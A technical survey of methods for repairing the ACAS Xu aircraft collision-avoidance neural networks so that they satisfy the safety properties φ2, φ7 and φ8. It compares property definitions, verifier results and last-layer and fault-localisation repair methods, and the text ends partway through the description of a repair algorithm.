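# Repairing ACAS Xu neural networks that violate their safety properties

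## The networks, the lookup table and the properties they break

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft ("intruders") and advises the remote pilot whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Its developers computed this advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table is too big for the computers certified for use in aircraft, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it, and 45 networks from an early prototype became a public test case in 2017. These networks are very small by current standards, so a computer program can prove that a statement about them holds for every input in a given range. Researchers have used such programs to show that most of the 45 break at least one of ten simple safety requirements. The networks have since become a standard test for repair, which means changing a trained network so that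 it meets a requirement it used to break, while altering little else about its behaviour.

### What the lookup table holds

The table comes from an optimisation. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each pair of state and action. The rewards favour avoiding collisions and penalise needless alerts. Dynamic programming then computes a value Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s by repeating the update

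Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

where R is the reward, T the transition probability, γ a discount factor, the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The resulting values are the entries of the table.

Seven variables describe a state:

- the distance ρ from the aircraft carrying the system (the "ownship") to the intruder
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading
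- the intruder's heading ψ, relative to the ownship's heading
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time τ until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

There are five possible advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means no turn is needed. Weak left (WL) and weak right (WR) call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left (SL) and strong right (SR) call for a turn at 3 degrees per second.

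*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a lookup table of 120 million grid points with five scores at each, or 600 million numbers. The table takes over 2 GB, even after its designers thinned the original grid by a factor of 180. Legacy avionics could hold less than about 120 MB. Storing only the best advisory for each state would save space, but ACAS Xu needs the scores themselves. Its sensor readings are uncertain, so the system averages the scores over several weighted estimates of the true state. When there is more than one intruder, it also combines the scores computed for each.

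### From one table to 45 networks

In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with a single network of about 600,000 parameters, which cut storage by a factor of 1000 (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). But the network took about 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, and the system may have to evaluate hundreds of states in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore split the training data by nine values of τ and the five previous advisories, and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one of these networks has to run for any given state, and computing advisories then took slightly less time than with the table.

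The compressed system also did well on average. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version had a near midair collision with probability 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, although it reversed the direction of its turns somewhat more often. Simulations test only a finite number of encounters, but a network is a continuous function that also produces outputs for all the inputs between them.

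The 45 public networks are those that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed in *Reluplex*. In each network's label, N(a,b), a gives the previous advisory and b gives the time τ until loss of vertical separation. The values of a from 1 to 5 stand for COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the values of b from 1 to 9 stand for τ = 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. N(2,3), for example, is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 5 seconds. These two variables select the network, and the other five of the seven are its inputs: ρ in feet, θ and ψ in radians (measured anticlockwise, so positive θ means the intruder is to the left), and the two speeds in feet per second. The five outputs are the scores of the five advisories.

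Each public network has six fully connected hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,305 weights and biases in total, and chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Julian and colleagues use slightly smaller networks, with 45 units in each hidden layer, and the opposite sign, so the highest score is chosen. A reader moving between the two papers has to reverse the inequalities.

### ReLU units, activation patterns and linear regions

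Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the result. If the result is positive, the unit is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs zero.

A network with one input x and two hidden units shows what follows from this. Let its output be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1).

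For x below 0, both units are inactive and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active and f(x) = x. Above 1, both are active and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph is flat up to x = 0, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 1, and then falls.

An input's activation pattern is the list of units that are active for it. The set of all inputs that share a pattern is a linear region, and inside it the network is one linear function. The example has three linear regions. A fourth pattern, with only the second unit active, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a linear region is a convex body with flat faces in five-dimensional space. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Far fewer occur, but there are still too many to check one by one, and this causes most of the difficulty of both verification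 and repair.

### Three of the ten properties

A property consists of a region of inputs and a set of permitted outputs. A network satisfies the property if every input in the region produces a permitted output. Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, φ1 to φ10. Repair research has focused mainly on φ2, φ7 and φ8.

φ2 says that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, COC must not have the highest score of the five. φ7 says that if there is plenty of time before vertical separation is lost, the network must never advise a strong turn. φ8 applies with the same ample time and a previous advisory of weak left, when the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction; the network must then advise either COC or weak left again. In the last row of the table below, the abbreviation of an advisory stands for its score.

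| | φ2 | φ7 | φ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | N(a,b) for a ≥ 2 and all b | N(1,9) | N(2,9) |
| ρ (ft) | at least 55,947.691 | 0 to 60,760 | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ (rad) | any | −π to π | −π to −0.75π |
| ψ (rad) | any | −π to π | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | 100 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | at most 60 | 0 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Required | COC < max(WL, WR, SL, SR) | min(COC, WL, WR) < min(SL, SR) | min(COC, WL) ≤ min(WR, SL, SR) |

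The distance in φ2 is a little over nine nautical miles, and the speeds are roughly 680 knots for the ownship and 36 for the intruder. φ7 has by far the largest region because it leaves both angles free and allows wide ranges of distance and speed.

φ2 is a weaker demand than it may seem. Because the lowest score wins, the highest score belongs to the advisory that the network ranks last. A network that breaks φ2 ranks COC last, and a repair could move COC up to fourth place without changing a single advisory that the pilot receives. It is also doubtful whether breaking φ2 is a fault at all. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable, because the networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advisory, and φ2 concerns only networks whose previous advisory was a turn. φ7 and φ8, by contrast, restrict which advisory the network issues.

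### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and searches the input region the property covers for an input whose output breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either. Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, was the first verifier to handle networks of this size. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, credit the ACAS Xu system with prompting a large body of verification research. The field's annual competition still included the networks among its benchmarks in July 2026.

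A counterexample to an ACAS Xu property is a list of five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds). For φ2, the numbers lie within the bounds above and give COC the highest score. For φ7, they make N(1,9) score a strong turn lowest, and for φ8 they make N(2,9) advise weak right or a strong turn. Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding the numbers to the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers did this for every counterexample submitted. They counted a violation as fully confirmed only if both the input and the recomputed output met the conditions exactly, because a small tolerance can make a property that holds appear to fail.

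Reluplex took about eleven hours to find a counterexample for φ8, an input at which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind. Reluplex timed out on φ7. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) later tested its repair method on violating networks that included N(1,9), with φ7 as the property to be repaired.

A single counterexample shows little about how far a violation extends. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues mapped the output of N(2,1) with the intruder's heading fixed at −70 degrees, the ownship flying at 1,185 feet per second and the intruder at 7.5. The positions where the network ranked COC last filled a whole area of the map. This is expected because the network is a continuous function, so if an output lies strictly outside the permitted set, the outputs for nearby inputs do too.

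### The missing training data, and HorizontalCAS

The training data for the ACAS Xu networks are not public, so researchers who want to retrain a network usually have to draw their examples from the network itself, including its faulty outputs. HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu, avoids this problem. Julian and Kochenderfer built it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) and published the code. Its table has 21.8 million states, and they report solving for it in a few minutes. Anyone with the code can therefore compute the scores and compare a network with the table it imitates. Researchers still use the system, for instance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

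HorizontalCAS has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu but fixes the speeds at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, which leaves ρ, θ and ψ as inputs. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and τ, with τ set to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds. The system rounds values of τ in between down. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units, or about 2,800 parameters, and the system chooses the advisory with the highest score.

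The ACAS Xu properties cannot be applied unchanged to HorizontalCAS. φ2 requires an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and φ8 requires at least 600, but speeds in HorizontalCAS encounters are far below both. φ7 applies to a network for τ = 100 seconds, which has no counterpart in HorizontalCAS. Testing repair on HorizontalCAS therefore requires new properties, and success there is only indirect evidence that a repair method would work on the public ACAS Xu networks.

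### What counts as a repair

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines repair as modifying a trained network's weights and biases so that its output satisfies a given constraint for a given set of inputs. A network that always answered COC would satisfy φ7 and φ8, so the paper's definition of minimal repair also requires the new network to keep the old one's structure and to minimize the original training loss over the original inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) instead allows the repaired network to have any structure and minimizes the change in its outputs.

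Fu and Li also distinguish pointwise repair from region-wise repair, which they call "area repair". Pointwise repair corrects the output on each of a finite list of inputs that the network gets wrong. Region-wise repair must make the property hold for all the infinitely many inputs in a region. A repair of either kind is provable if it comes with a proof that the property holds on the inputs in question.

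The one-input network from above shows how pointwise repair can differ from repair of a whole region. Suppose the property is that f(x) must not exceed 0.8 for any x between 0 and 2. The original network breaks it for every x between 0.8 and 1.2, and a verifier might return the counterexample x = 1, where the output is 1. Changing the bias of the second unit from −1 to −0.9 lowers f(1) to exactly 0.8, which is a successful pointwise repair. But every input between 0.8 and 1 still breaks the property, because the peak has moved to x = 0.9, where the output is 0.9. A bias of −0.8 lowers the peak to exactly 0.8 and so repairs the whole region. It also changes the output for every x above 0.8, including inputs that already satisfied the property. At x = 1.5, for example, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

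## Stating what has to be repaired

A repair task consists of one network and one property that it breaks. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, found 36 such tasks among the 45 ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Networks that break it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| φ2 | N(2,1) to N(2,9); N(3,1), N(3,2) and N(3,4) to N(3,9); N(4,1) and N(4,3) to N(4,9); N(5,1) to N(5,9) | 34 |
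| φ7 | N(1,9) | 1 |
| φ8 | N(2,9) | 1 |

N(2,9) appears twice, so the tasks involve 35 different networks. The extent of the fault varies widely among them. Dong and colleagues cut each property's region into smaller boxes and count the boxes that need repair. For φ2, the count ranges from 2 in N(5,3) to 22 in N(5,1).

### Do N(3,3) and N(4,2) break φ2?

φ2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and the list above leaves out only two of them, N(3,3) and N(4,2). Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, report repairing φ2 violations in all 36, including those two. The matching totals are a coincidence. Dong and colleagues reach 36 by adding up the tasks for three properties, while Ma and colleagues count 36 networks for φ2 alone.

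Results from the 2026 verification competition are relevant to the disagreement. Ladner and colleagues list 186 ACAS Xu instances by number, without naming the network or the property. Four properties on 45 networks each, plus six single cases, make 186. If the list runs through φ1 to φ4 in network order and then through φ5 to φ10, instance 73 tests φ2 on N(4,2). The results fit this order. Instance 73 is the only one between N(4,1) and N(5,9) where φ2 holds, as in Dong and colleagues' list, and only the φ7 and φ8 instances among the last six have counterexamples.

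Six tools proved that instance 73 has no counterexample, taking between about 4 and 68 seconds, so N(4,2) almost certainly satisfies φ2. The evidence that N(3,3) also satisfies φ2 is its absence from Dong and colleagues' list. Reluplex had timed out on φ7, but the fastest tool in the competition found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

Counts also depend on which networks an author tests. On the same reading of the list, the competition applies φ2 to all 45 networks, including N(1,1) to N(1,9), which Katz and colleagues left out. Any violations among those nine would raise the total above 34, but that would not mean the earlier count was wrong.

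### What a φ2 repair changes

Suppose that a network produces the following scores for some input in φ2's region:

| COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The network violates φ2 because COC has the highest score. It advises weak left, which has the lowest. Lowering COC's score to 0.79 satisfies φ2, because strong right then has the highest score, but the network still advises weak left. The advisory would change only if COC's score fell below 0.50.

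A repair can also satisfy φ2 while making the advice worse. Raising the score of weak left from 0.50 to 0.95 makes it the highest in place of COC, so φ2 holds, but the advisory switches from weak left to weak right. φ2 does not restrict which turn the network advises, so a proof of φ2 would not reveal the switch.

Even the repair that looks harmless could change the advisory in the full system, because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several estimates of the aircraft's state. Suppose the scores above come from one estimate, and a second, equally weighted estimate gives COC 0.20, weak left 0.55 and every other advisory more than 0.55. Before the repair, the averages are 0.55 for COC and 0.525 for weak left, so the system advises weak left. When the repair lowers COC to 0.79 in the first estimate, its average falls to 0.495 and the system advises COC. These numbers are invented, and nearby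 states may rarely have such different scores, but the example shows that comparing advisories one input at a time can miss an effect of the repair.

### Three versions of φ2

Dong and colleagues enforce φ2 as Katz and colleagues defined it: COC must not have the highest score. Ma and colleagues enforce something else. In the appendix that defines their task, the score of COC must be less than or equal to each of the other four, and they note that the lowest score wins. The network must therefore advise COC throughout the region. (An ACAS Xu example earlier in their paper has the inequality the other way round, although its stated aim is also to make the network output COC.)

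Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a third version of φ2 in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, which estimates the probability that a network behaves safely when its inputs are noisy. They describe the property as requiring the network not to output COC, and call an output unsafe if COC has the lowest score.

The three versions treat the example very differently:

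| Version | Requirement for COC | Original scores | Change needed to COC | Advisory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Not the highest score | Break it | From 0.90 to below 0.80 | Weak left |
| Ma and colleagues | The lowest score | Break it | From 0.90 to below 0.50 | COC |
| Li and colleagues | Not the lowest score | Satisfy it | None | Weak left |

Ma and colleagues' version is stricter than the original. COC cannot have both the lowest and the highest score unless all five scores are equal, so a network that satisfies their version also satisfies φ2, ties aside. But a network can satisfy φ2 and still violate their version. N(3,3) or N(4,2) would violate it by advising a turn at a single input in the region. The stricter requirement would explain why they have 36 networks to repair, although they do not discuss the difference and cite Dong and colleagues for the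 claim that more than 30 networks violate the property.

Li and colleagues' wording may be a slip. They report that N(1,6) is safe with a probability of at least 0.98. This network is used when the previous advisory was COC and would tend to repeat it, so it should fail often if advising COC were the violation. The result makes more sense if the violation is ranking COC last, as in the original φ2.

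Ma and colleagues' version of φ2 is thus a harder repair task than the original, and one with a real effect on the advice. Their count of repaired networks is also not directly comparable with a count for the original φ2.

### Properties that allow alternatives

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give a general statement of the repair problem. They express a property through a satisfaction function, f, which turns a network's output into a single number. The number is zero or more if the property permits the output, and negative otherwise. To repair a network N with weights and biases θ is then to

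minimise J(θ) subject to f(N(x)) ≥ 0 for every input x in the property's region.

J measures how well the repaired network still performs its original task, for example by the training loss or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Region-wise repair involves infinitely many constraints.

If ties count as permitted, the following satisfaction functions express the three properties:

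- φ2: max(WL, WR, SL, SR) − COC
- φ7: min(SL, SR) − min(COC, WL, WR)
- φ8: min(WR, SL, SR) − min(COC, WL).

In the φ2 example, the function rises from 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 before the repair to 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 after it.

φ7 and φ8 each contain an "or". φ8 holds if COC scores no higher than weak right, strong left and strong right, or if weak left scores no higher than those three. That makes two alternatives with three inequalities each. φ7 has three alternatives (COC, weak left or weak right must beat both strong turns) with two inequalities each.

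This is a problem for repair methods that use linear programming. A linear program finds the best values for a set of variables under linear inequalities, all of which must hold at once. It can express "and" but not "or". One consequence is that if a linear program permits two outputs, it also permits the output halfway between them. φ8 does not work like that:

| | COC | WL | WR | SL | SR | Advisory |
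|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | COC (permitted) |
| Second output | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Weak left (permitted) |
| Halfway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Weak right (forbidden) |

The original φ2 also contains an "or", since COC has to score lower than at least one of four other advisories. A repair method can easily choose which one by requiring COC, for each input, to score lower than whichever of the four is highest. This never forces a change of advisory. Ma and colleagues' version has no "or", because all four of its inequalities must hold. Their method accepts only properties of that form, which may be why they did not use the original.

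Alternatives are easier to handle in verification than in repair. The competition's format describes counterexamples and allows an "or" in the description. In a counterexample to φ8, weak right, strong left or strong right scores lower than both COC and weak left. A verifier can search for each of these three cases separately, and φ8 holds if all three searches prove that no counterexample exists. Repair cannot be split this way, because a single set of weights has to work for every input.

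A linear-programming method must therefore pick one alternative for each input before it starts. Suppose that N(2,9) gives COC 0.60, weak left 0.52, weak right 0.70, strong left 0.50 and strong right 0.80. It advises strong left, which φ8 forbids. Making it advise weak left takes a change of just over 0.02, and making it advise COC takes just over 0.10. The obvious rule is to pick the alternative that needs the smaller change.

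This rule can still fail because it treats each input separately. All inputs share the same weights, so the best choice for one may conflict with the best choice for another. The linear program may then have no solution, or only one that changes the network greatly, even when a different combination of choices would have worked well. Trying every combination is infeasible because 100 counterexamples to φ8 allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and 100 counterexamples to φ7 allow 3¹⁰⁰. A mixed-integer program can express the "or" directly with variables that can only be 0 or 1, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

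In region-wise repair, requiring one fixed advisory can also change the network's output unnecessarily. If the boundary between COC and weak left runs through the part of the region under repair, requiring weak left everywhere in that part would change COC to weak left at inputs where φ8 permits both. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for instance, repaired a strengthened φ8 in 2021.

Methods based on gradient descent do not need one alternative to be fixed in advance. They can adjust the weights to raise the satisfaction function. For φ8, this means lowering the score of COC or weak left, whichever is lower at that moment, or raising the lowest score among the forbidden advisories. In effect, these methods also favour the nearest alternative, but which one is nearest can change during training.

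### The tests a repair must pass

For Boetius and colleagues, the primary goal of repair is to satisfy the specification, and the key secondary goal is to keep the network performing well at its intended task. In practice, five tests check whether a repair meets these goals.

The repaired network must satisfy the property, which for φ2, φ7 and φ8 means a proof for the whole region. Papers measure success differently. Ma and colleagues report the proportion of the required properties that the repaired network satisfies, which should be 100% for a provable repair. Dong and colleagues report the proportion of boxes that they repaired, but a network with even one unrepaired box still violates the property. They suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls in such a box, which may be sensible in operation but does not make the property true.

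**Similar faults disappear too.** This is called generalization, and it matters most for pointwise repair. Ma and colleagues measure it as the proportion of a separate set of inputs for which the repaired network gives a permitted output. They use a network that reads handwritten digits to show that a repair can correct every input it was given and still generalize poorly. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, they gave Fu and Li's method 100 corrupted images to correct. It corrected all of them and kept the accuracy on clean images at 96.29%, but average accuracy on other images with the same corruptions rose only from 75.26% to 75.39%. Ma and colleagues compare the result to a lookup table. In region-wise repair, a proof already covers every similar fault inside the region, so generalization matters only for inputs outside it.

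**Other behaviour stays the same.** Drawdown is the loss of correct behaviour on inputs that did not need repair. With image classifiers, researchers can measure it as a fall in accuracy on a test set. Without such data for ACAS Xu, Dong and colleagues measure network fidelity instead:

fidelity = (number of test inputs for which the two networks agree) / (number of test inputs).

For each task, Dong and colleagues draw 10,000 test inputs from the property's region, keeping only those for which the original network already satisfied the property. This suits their method, which uses the repaired networks only inside the faulty boxes and the original network everywhere else. It would be a poor test of a method that changes one network for all inputs, because such a method can lose accuracy outside the region. In their image experiments, when they ran networks repaired for one small region on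 the whole test set, their largest digit classifier kept on average only 65.52% of its original accuracy.

Agreement also depends on how a network's prediction is defined. Dong and colleagues define it as the output with the highest score, the usual convention for classifiers. In the public ACAS Xu networks, that output is the lowest-ranked advisory. If Dong and colleagues used this definition for ACAS Xu as well, their fidelity figures do not show how often the advisory stayed the same.

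For ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues report whether each repair succeeded, how long it took and how many pieces the method divided the region into, but they do not measure drawdown. A network that always advised COC would satisfy φ7, φ8 and their version of φ2, so one can infer little about the rest of the network's behaviour from success alone.

**Other properties should remain true.** N(2,9) violates both φ2 and φ8, which Dong and colleagues treat as two separate repair tasks. The two properties do not conflict, since φ2 concerns very slow intruders and φ8 much faster ones. But any method that changes the network's shared weights to fix one can worsen violations of the other. Boetius and colleagues note that their formulation can handle several properties by adding constraints for each.

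Properties that already hold need the same protection. If the competition's instances follow the order described above, all 36 networks covered by φ2 satisfy φ3 and φ4, so a φ2 repair must preserve at least those two. Rechecking them afterwards should be quick, as competition tools usually proved each one in a few seconds.

The running time is acceptable. Dong and colleagues allow an hour for each task, and successful ACAS Xu repairs took about six minutes on average. φ7 took longest, at 9.74 minutes, which they attribute to the size of its region. The verifier accounted for 99.98% of the average time, so the running time of a method that calls a verifier after every change depends mainly on how fast the verifier is and how often the method calls it. Times from different papers are hard to compare for this reason, and because a stricter version of φ2 can require a different amount of work.

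## Changing selected weights to correct known counterexamples

The most direct way to repair a network is to collect some counterexamples and change a few weights until each one gets a permitted output. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, so these methods need a way to select which ones to change. Some always edit the last layer, because the changes are easy to calculate there. Others search for the hidden units that contribute most to the violation and edit their weights.

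### Why the last layer is easier to edit

The last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network produces 50 values, known as features. The output layer multiplies them by a row of 50 weights for each advisory and adds a bias, which gives that advisory's score. If only the output layer changes, the features for a given input stay the same. Each score is then a linear function of the new weights, and a requirement such as "COC must score no higher than strong right" is a linear inequality. A linear program can therefore find the smallest edit that meets such a requirement for every counterexample on a list. (For a property with an "or", the user still has to pick one alternative for each input beforehand.)

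An edit to an earlier layer has to pass through ReLU units before it reaches the scores, and the problem stops being linear. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use a small network to illustrate this. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. For the input (3, 4), the weighted sums at the hidden units are 3 − 2·4 = −5 and 2·3 − 4 = 2, so the units output 0 and 2. The network's first output is unit 1 minus unit 2, and its second output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Suppose that the first output should be at least as large as the second, which means that unit 1 must output at least as much as unit 2. Two quite different edits to the first layer achieve this, but a mixture of them does not:

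| Edit to the first layer | Sum at unit 1 | Sum at unit 2 | Outputs of the units | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 2 | 0 and 2 | Fails |
| Raise both weights of unit 1 by 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | Holds |
| Lower both weights of unit 2 by 2/7 | −5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Holds |
| Half of each edit | −1.5 | 1 | 0 and 1 | Fails |

The halfway edit fails, just as the halfway output did for φ8, so no linear program can describe this problem. If several layers change at once, the problem also contains products of unknown weights, which makes it harder.

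One way to edit a single earlier layer is to treat the edit as a verification problem, as Goldberger and colleagues do. They hold the input fixed, treat the weight changes as the inputs of a new network, and use a verifier to check whether any changes below a certain size produce a permitted output. They repeat the check with different size limits to find the smallest edit. Each extra counterexample adds another copy of the network to the problem, and the running time can grow exponentially with the total size. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later presented a tool that spreads the changes over several layers.

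Majd and colleagues use a mixed-integer program instead. For each input, it needs one 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU unit from the edited layer onwards. With 100 inputs, editing the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network would need 30,000 such variables, editing the sixth would need 5,000, and editing the output layer would need none.

For φ2, φ7 and φ8, some edit to the last layer can always repair the network, since a low enough bias for COC makes the network advise COC throughout the region. It is harder to find an edit with few side effects.

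### How the choice of norm affects other inputs

Suppose that a network has only two features and breaks φ2 at an input where they are 2 and 1. The COC row of weights is (1, 1), so COC scores 2 + 1 = 3, and the highest score among the other advisories is 2.5. Only the COC row may change. If a and b are the changes to its two weights, COC falls to 2.5 or below when

2a + b ≤ −0.5.

Many pairs of changes satisfy this, and which is the smallest depends on the norm, or measure of size. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. It favours the first weight, because a change there has twice the effect, and the smallest edit is (−0.25, 0). The L∞ norm counts only the largest single change. Once the first weight has changed, changing the second by the same amount costs nothing, so the smallest edit is (−1/6, −1/6). The two edits have the same effect on the counterexample but different effects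 elsewhere:

| Features | COC before | COC after (−0.25, 0) | COC after (−1/6, −1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |

Neither edit can create a new violation of φ2, because ReLU outputs are never negative and lowering the weights on them cannot raise COC's score. But either edit can change an advisory. If weak left has the lowest score at (0, 4) before the edit, 3.5, the L∞ edit switches the advisory to COC and the L1 edit does not. If weak left has the lowest score at (4, 0) before the edit, 3.2, only the L1 edit switches the advisory to COC.

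Goldberger and colleagues measured these side effects on a network that reads handwritten digits. They had trained it to give odd labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, which let an owner recognise a stolen copy. They then looked for the smallest edit to the last layer that would change the label of one or more watermarks. This is the same calculation as correcting a counterexample. The original network had an accuracy of 97% on ordinary digits. The table gives the average accuracy after the edit, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

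| Watermarks removed | Smallest edit in the L1 norm | Smallest edit in the L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% (56% to 97%) | 87% (86% to 88%) |
| 5 | 86% (51% to 97%) | 59% (47% to 80%) |

L1 edits did less damage on average but occasionally did a great deal. In the paper's illustrated example, the L1 edit changed one of the 1,500 weights in the last layer, while the L∞ edit changed nearly all of them. Edits can also affect inputs that resemble the ones they target. For example, one L1 edit aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of the 100.

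For a fixed set of inequalities, a standard trick turns minimising the L1 norm into a linear program. Each change w gets its own bound t, with −t ≤ w ≤ t, and the program minimises the sum of the bounds. Speed is therefore not a good reason to prefer the L∞ norm for last-layer repair. Goldberger and colleagues, however, write that the absolute values in the L1 norm rule out a linear program. They used a slower tool for that norm and stopped at five watermarks.

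### Last-layer edits on ACAS Xu

To repair a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues repeat the last-layer edit in a loop. Each time the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds it to a list and makes a new edit to the original network that corrects every counterexample on the list. The loop ends when the verifier proves the property.

In the two-feature example, after the L1 edit (−0.25, 0), a verifier might return an input with features 1 and 2, where COC now scores 2.75 and the highest rival again scores 2.5. The new edit must satisfy a + 2b ≤ −0.5 as well as the earlier inequality, so the smallest edit in the L1 norm is now (−1/6, −1/6). If the loop ends, its result is the smallest last-layer edit that satisfies the property, because any edit that works for the whole region also works for the listed inputs.

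The repair loop did not finish on ACAS Xu. Goldberger and colleagues tried it on one network, which they do not name. They say the property requires a weak turn or no turn, and they started from a counterexample that Katz and colleagues had found with Reluplex. This suggests that the property was φ8 and the network N(2,9), since Reluplex had timed out on φ7. The method made three edits, changing one weight in each of the first two and two weights in the third, none by more than about 0.003. Goldberger and colleagues stopped the verifier several days into the experiment, while it was still checking the third edited network. The counterexamples were fairly far apart, which the researchers took as a sign that the violation was not minor.

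This is weak evidence against last-layer repair, because the verifier's speed limited the loop. Verifiers have become much faster since then, as the 2026 competition results for φ7 show, so the loop could probably run for many more rounds today, although that alone would not ensure an acceptable final network.

Majd and colleagues object to minimising the change in the weights, because a small change there can still have a large effect on the outputs. They minimise

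Σ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ,

where yₙ is the repaired network's output for sample n, tₙ is the target output, and δ is the largest change to any weight or bias. The samples include inputs outside the faulty area, so the objective penalises side effects directly. For the last layer, this is a quadratic program, which means that the constraints are linear and the objective contains squares.

In their ACAS Xu test, they used a verifier to find counterexamples for network N(2,9), grouped them into two local sets, and corrected each set by editing the last layer. The largest weight change was 0.000098 for one set and 0.00114 for the other. They do not report the number of points, the solving time, or whether they ran the verifier on the edited network.

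The property Majd and colleagues use also differs from φ8. It requires both COC and weak left to score below the other three advisories, whereas φ8 requires only one of them to do so. Their version probably requires both because their method accepts only linear constraints that must all hold at once. Their input region also appears to be the network's full range rather than the narrow set of encounters in φ8. The result shows that tiny last-layer edits can correct clusters of counterexamples in N(2,9), but not that they can make the network satisfy φ8.

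### Finding the hidden units responsible

Dong and colleagues argue that changing the output layer is often too late in the network to make a repair. One experiment by Majd and colleagues supports this view. They trained a tiny network to rotate points by 45 degrees and then restricted its outputs to a certain area. The largest weight change was 0.76 when they edited the last layer, 0.44 for the second hidden layer and 0.39 for the first. The repaired network was also more accurate when they edited a hidden layer.

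Fault localisation means searching for the units that contribute most to a violation, so that a method can edit an earlier layer without having to consider every weight in it. Dong and colleagues combine it with verification:

1. A verifier called DeepPoly tries to prove the property for the whole region. It computes lower and upper bounds on the values in each layer, ending with the scores. The bounds may be too loose to prove a property that is in fact true.
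2. If the proof fails, the method cuts the region in half and tries each half separately. It goes on cutting until the verifier accepts no further split.
3. For each box that still needs repair, a mixed-integer program finds one counterexample.
4. The method computes a loss for the counterexample. For φ2, the loss is exp(COC) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five scores. With scores of 0.90 for COC and 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 for the others, it is 0.242. Lowering COC to 0.79, which satisfies φ2, reduces it to 0.222.
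5. For each hidden unit, the method computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. It selects the unit with the largest gradient.
6. It replaces that unit's output with a constant, equal to the output at the counterexample minus 0.35 times the gradient. A unit with an output of 1.20 and a gradient of 0.40 would from then on output 1.06 for every input in the box.
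7. The method checks the counterexample again. If the output is now permitted, DeepPoly tries to prove the property for the whole box. If either check fails, the method goes back to step 5.

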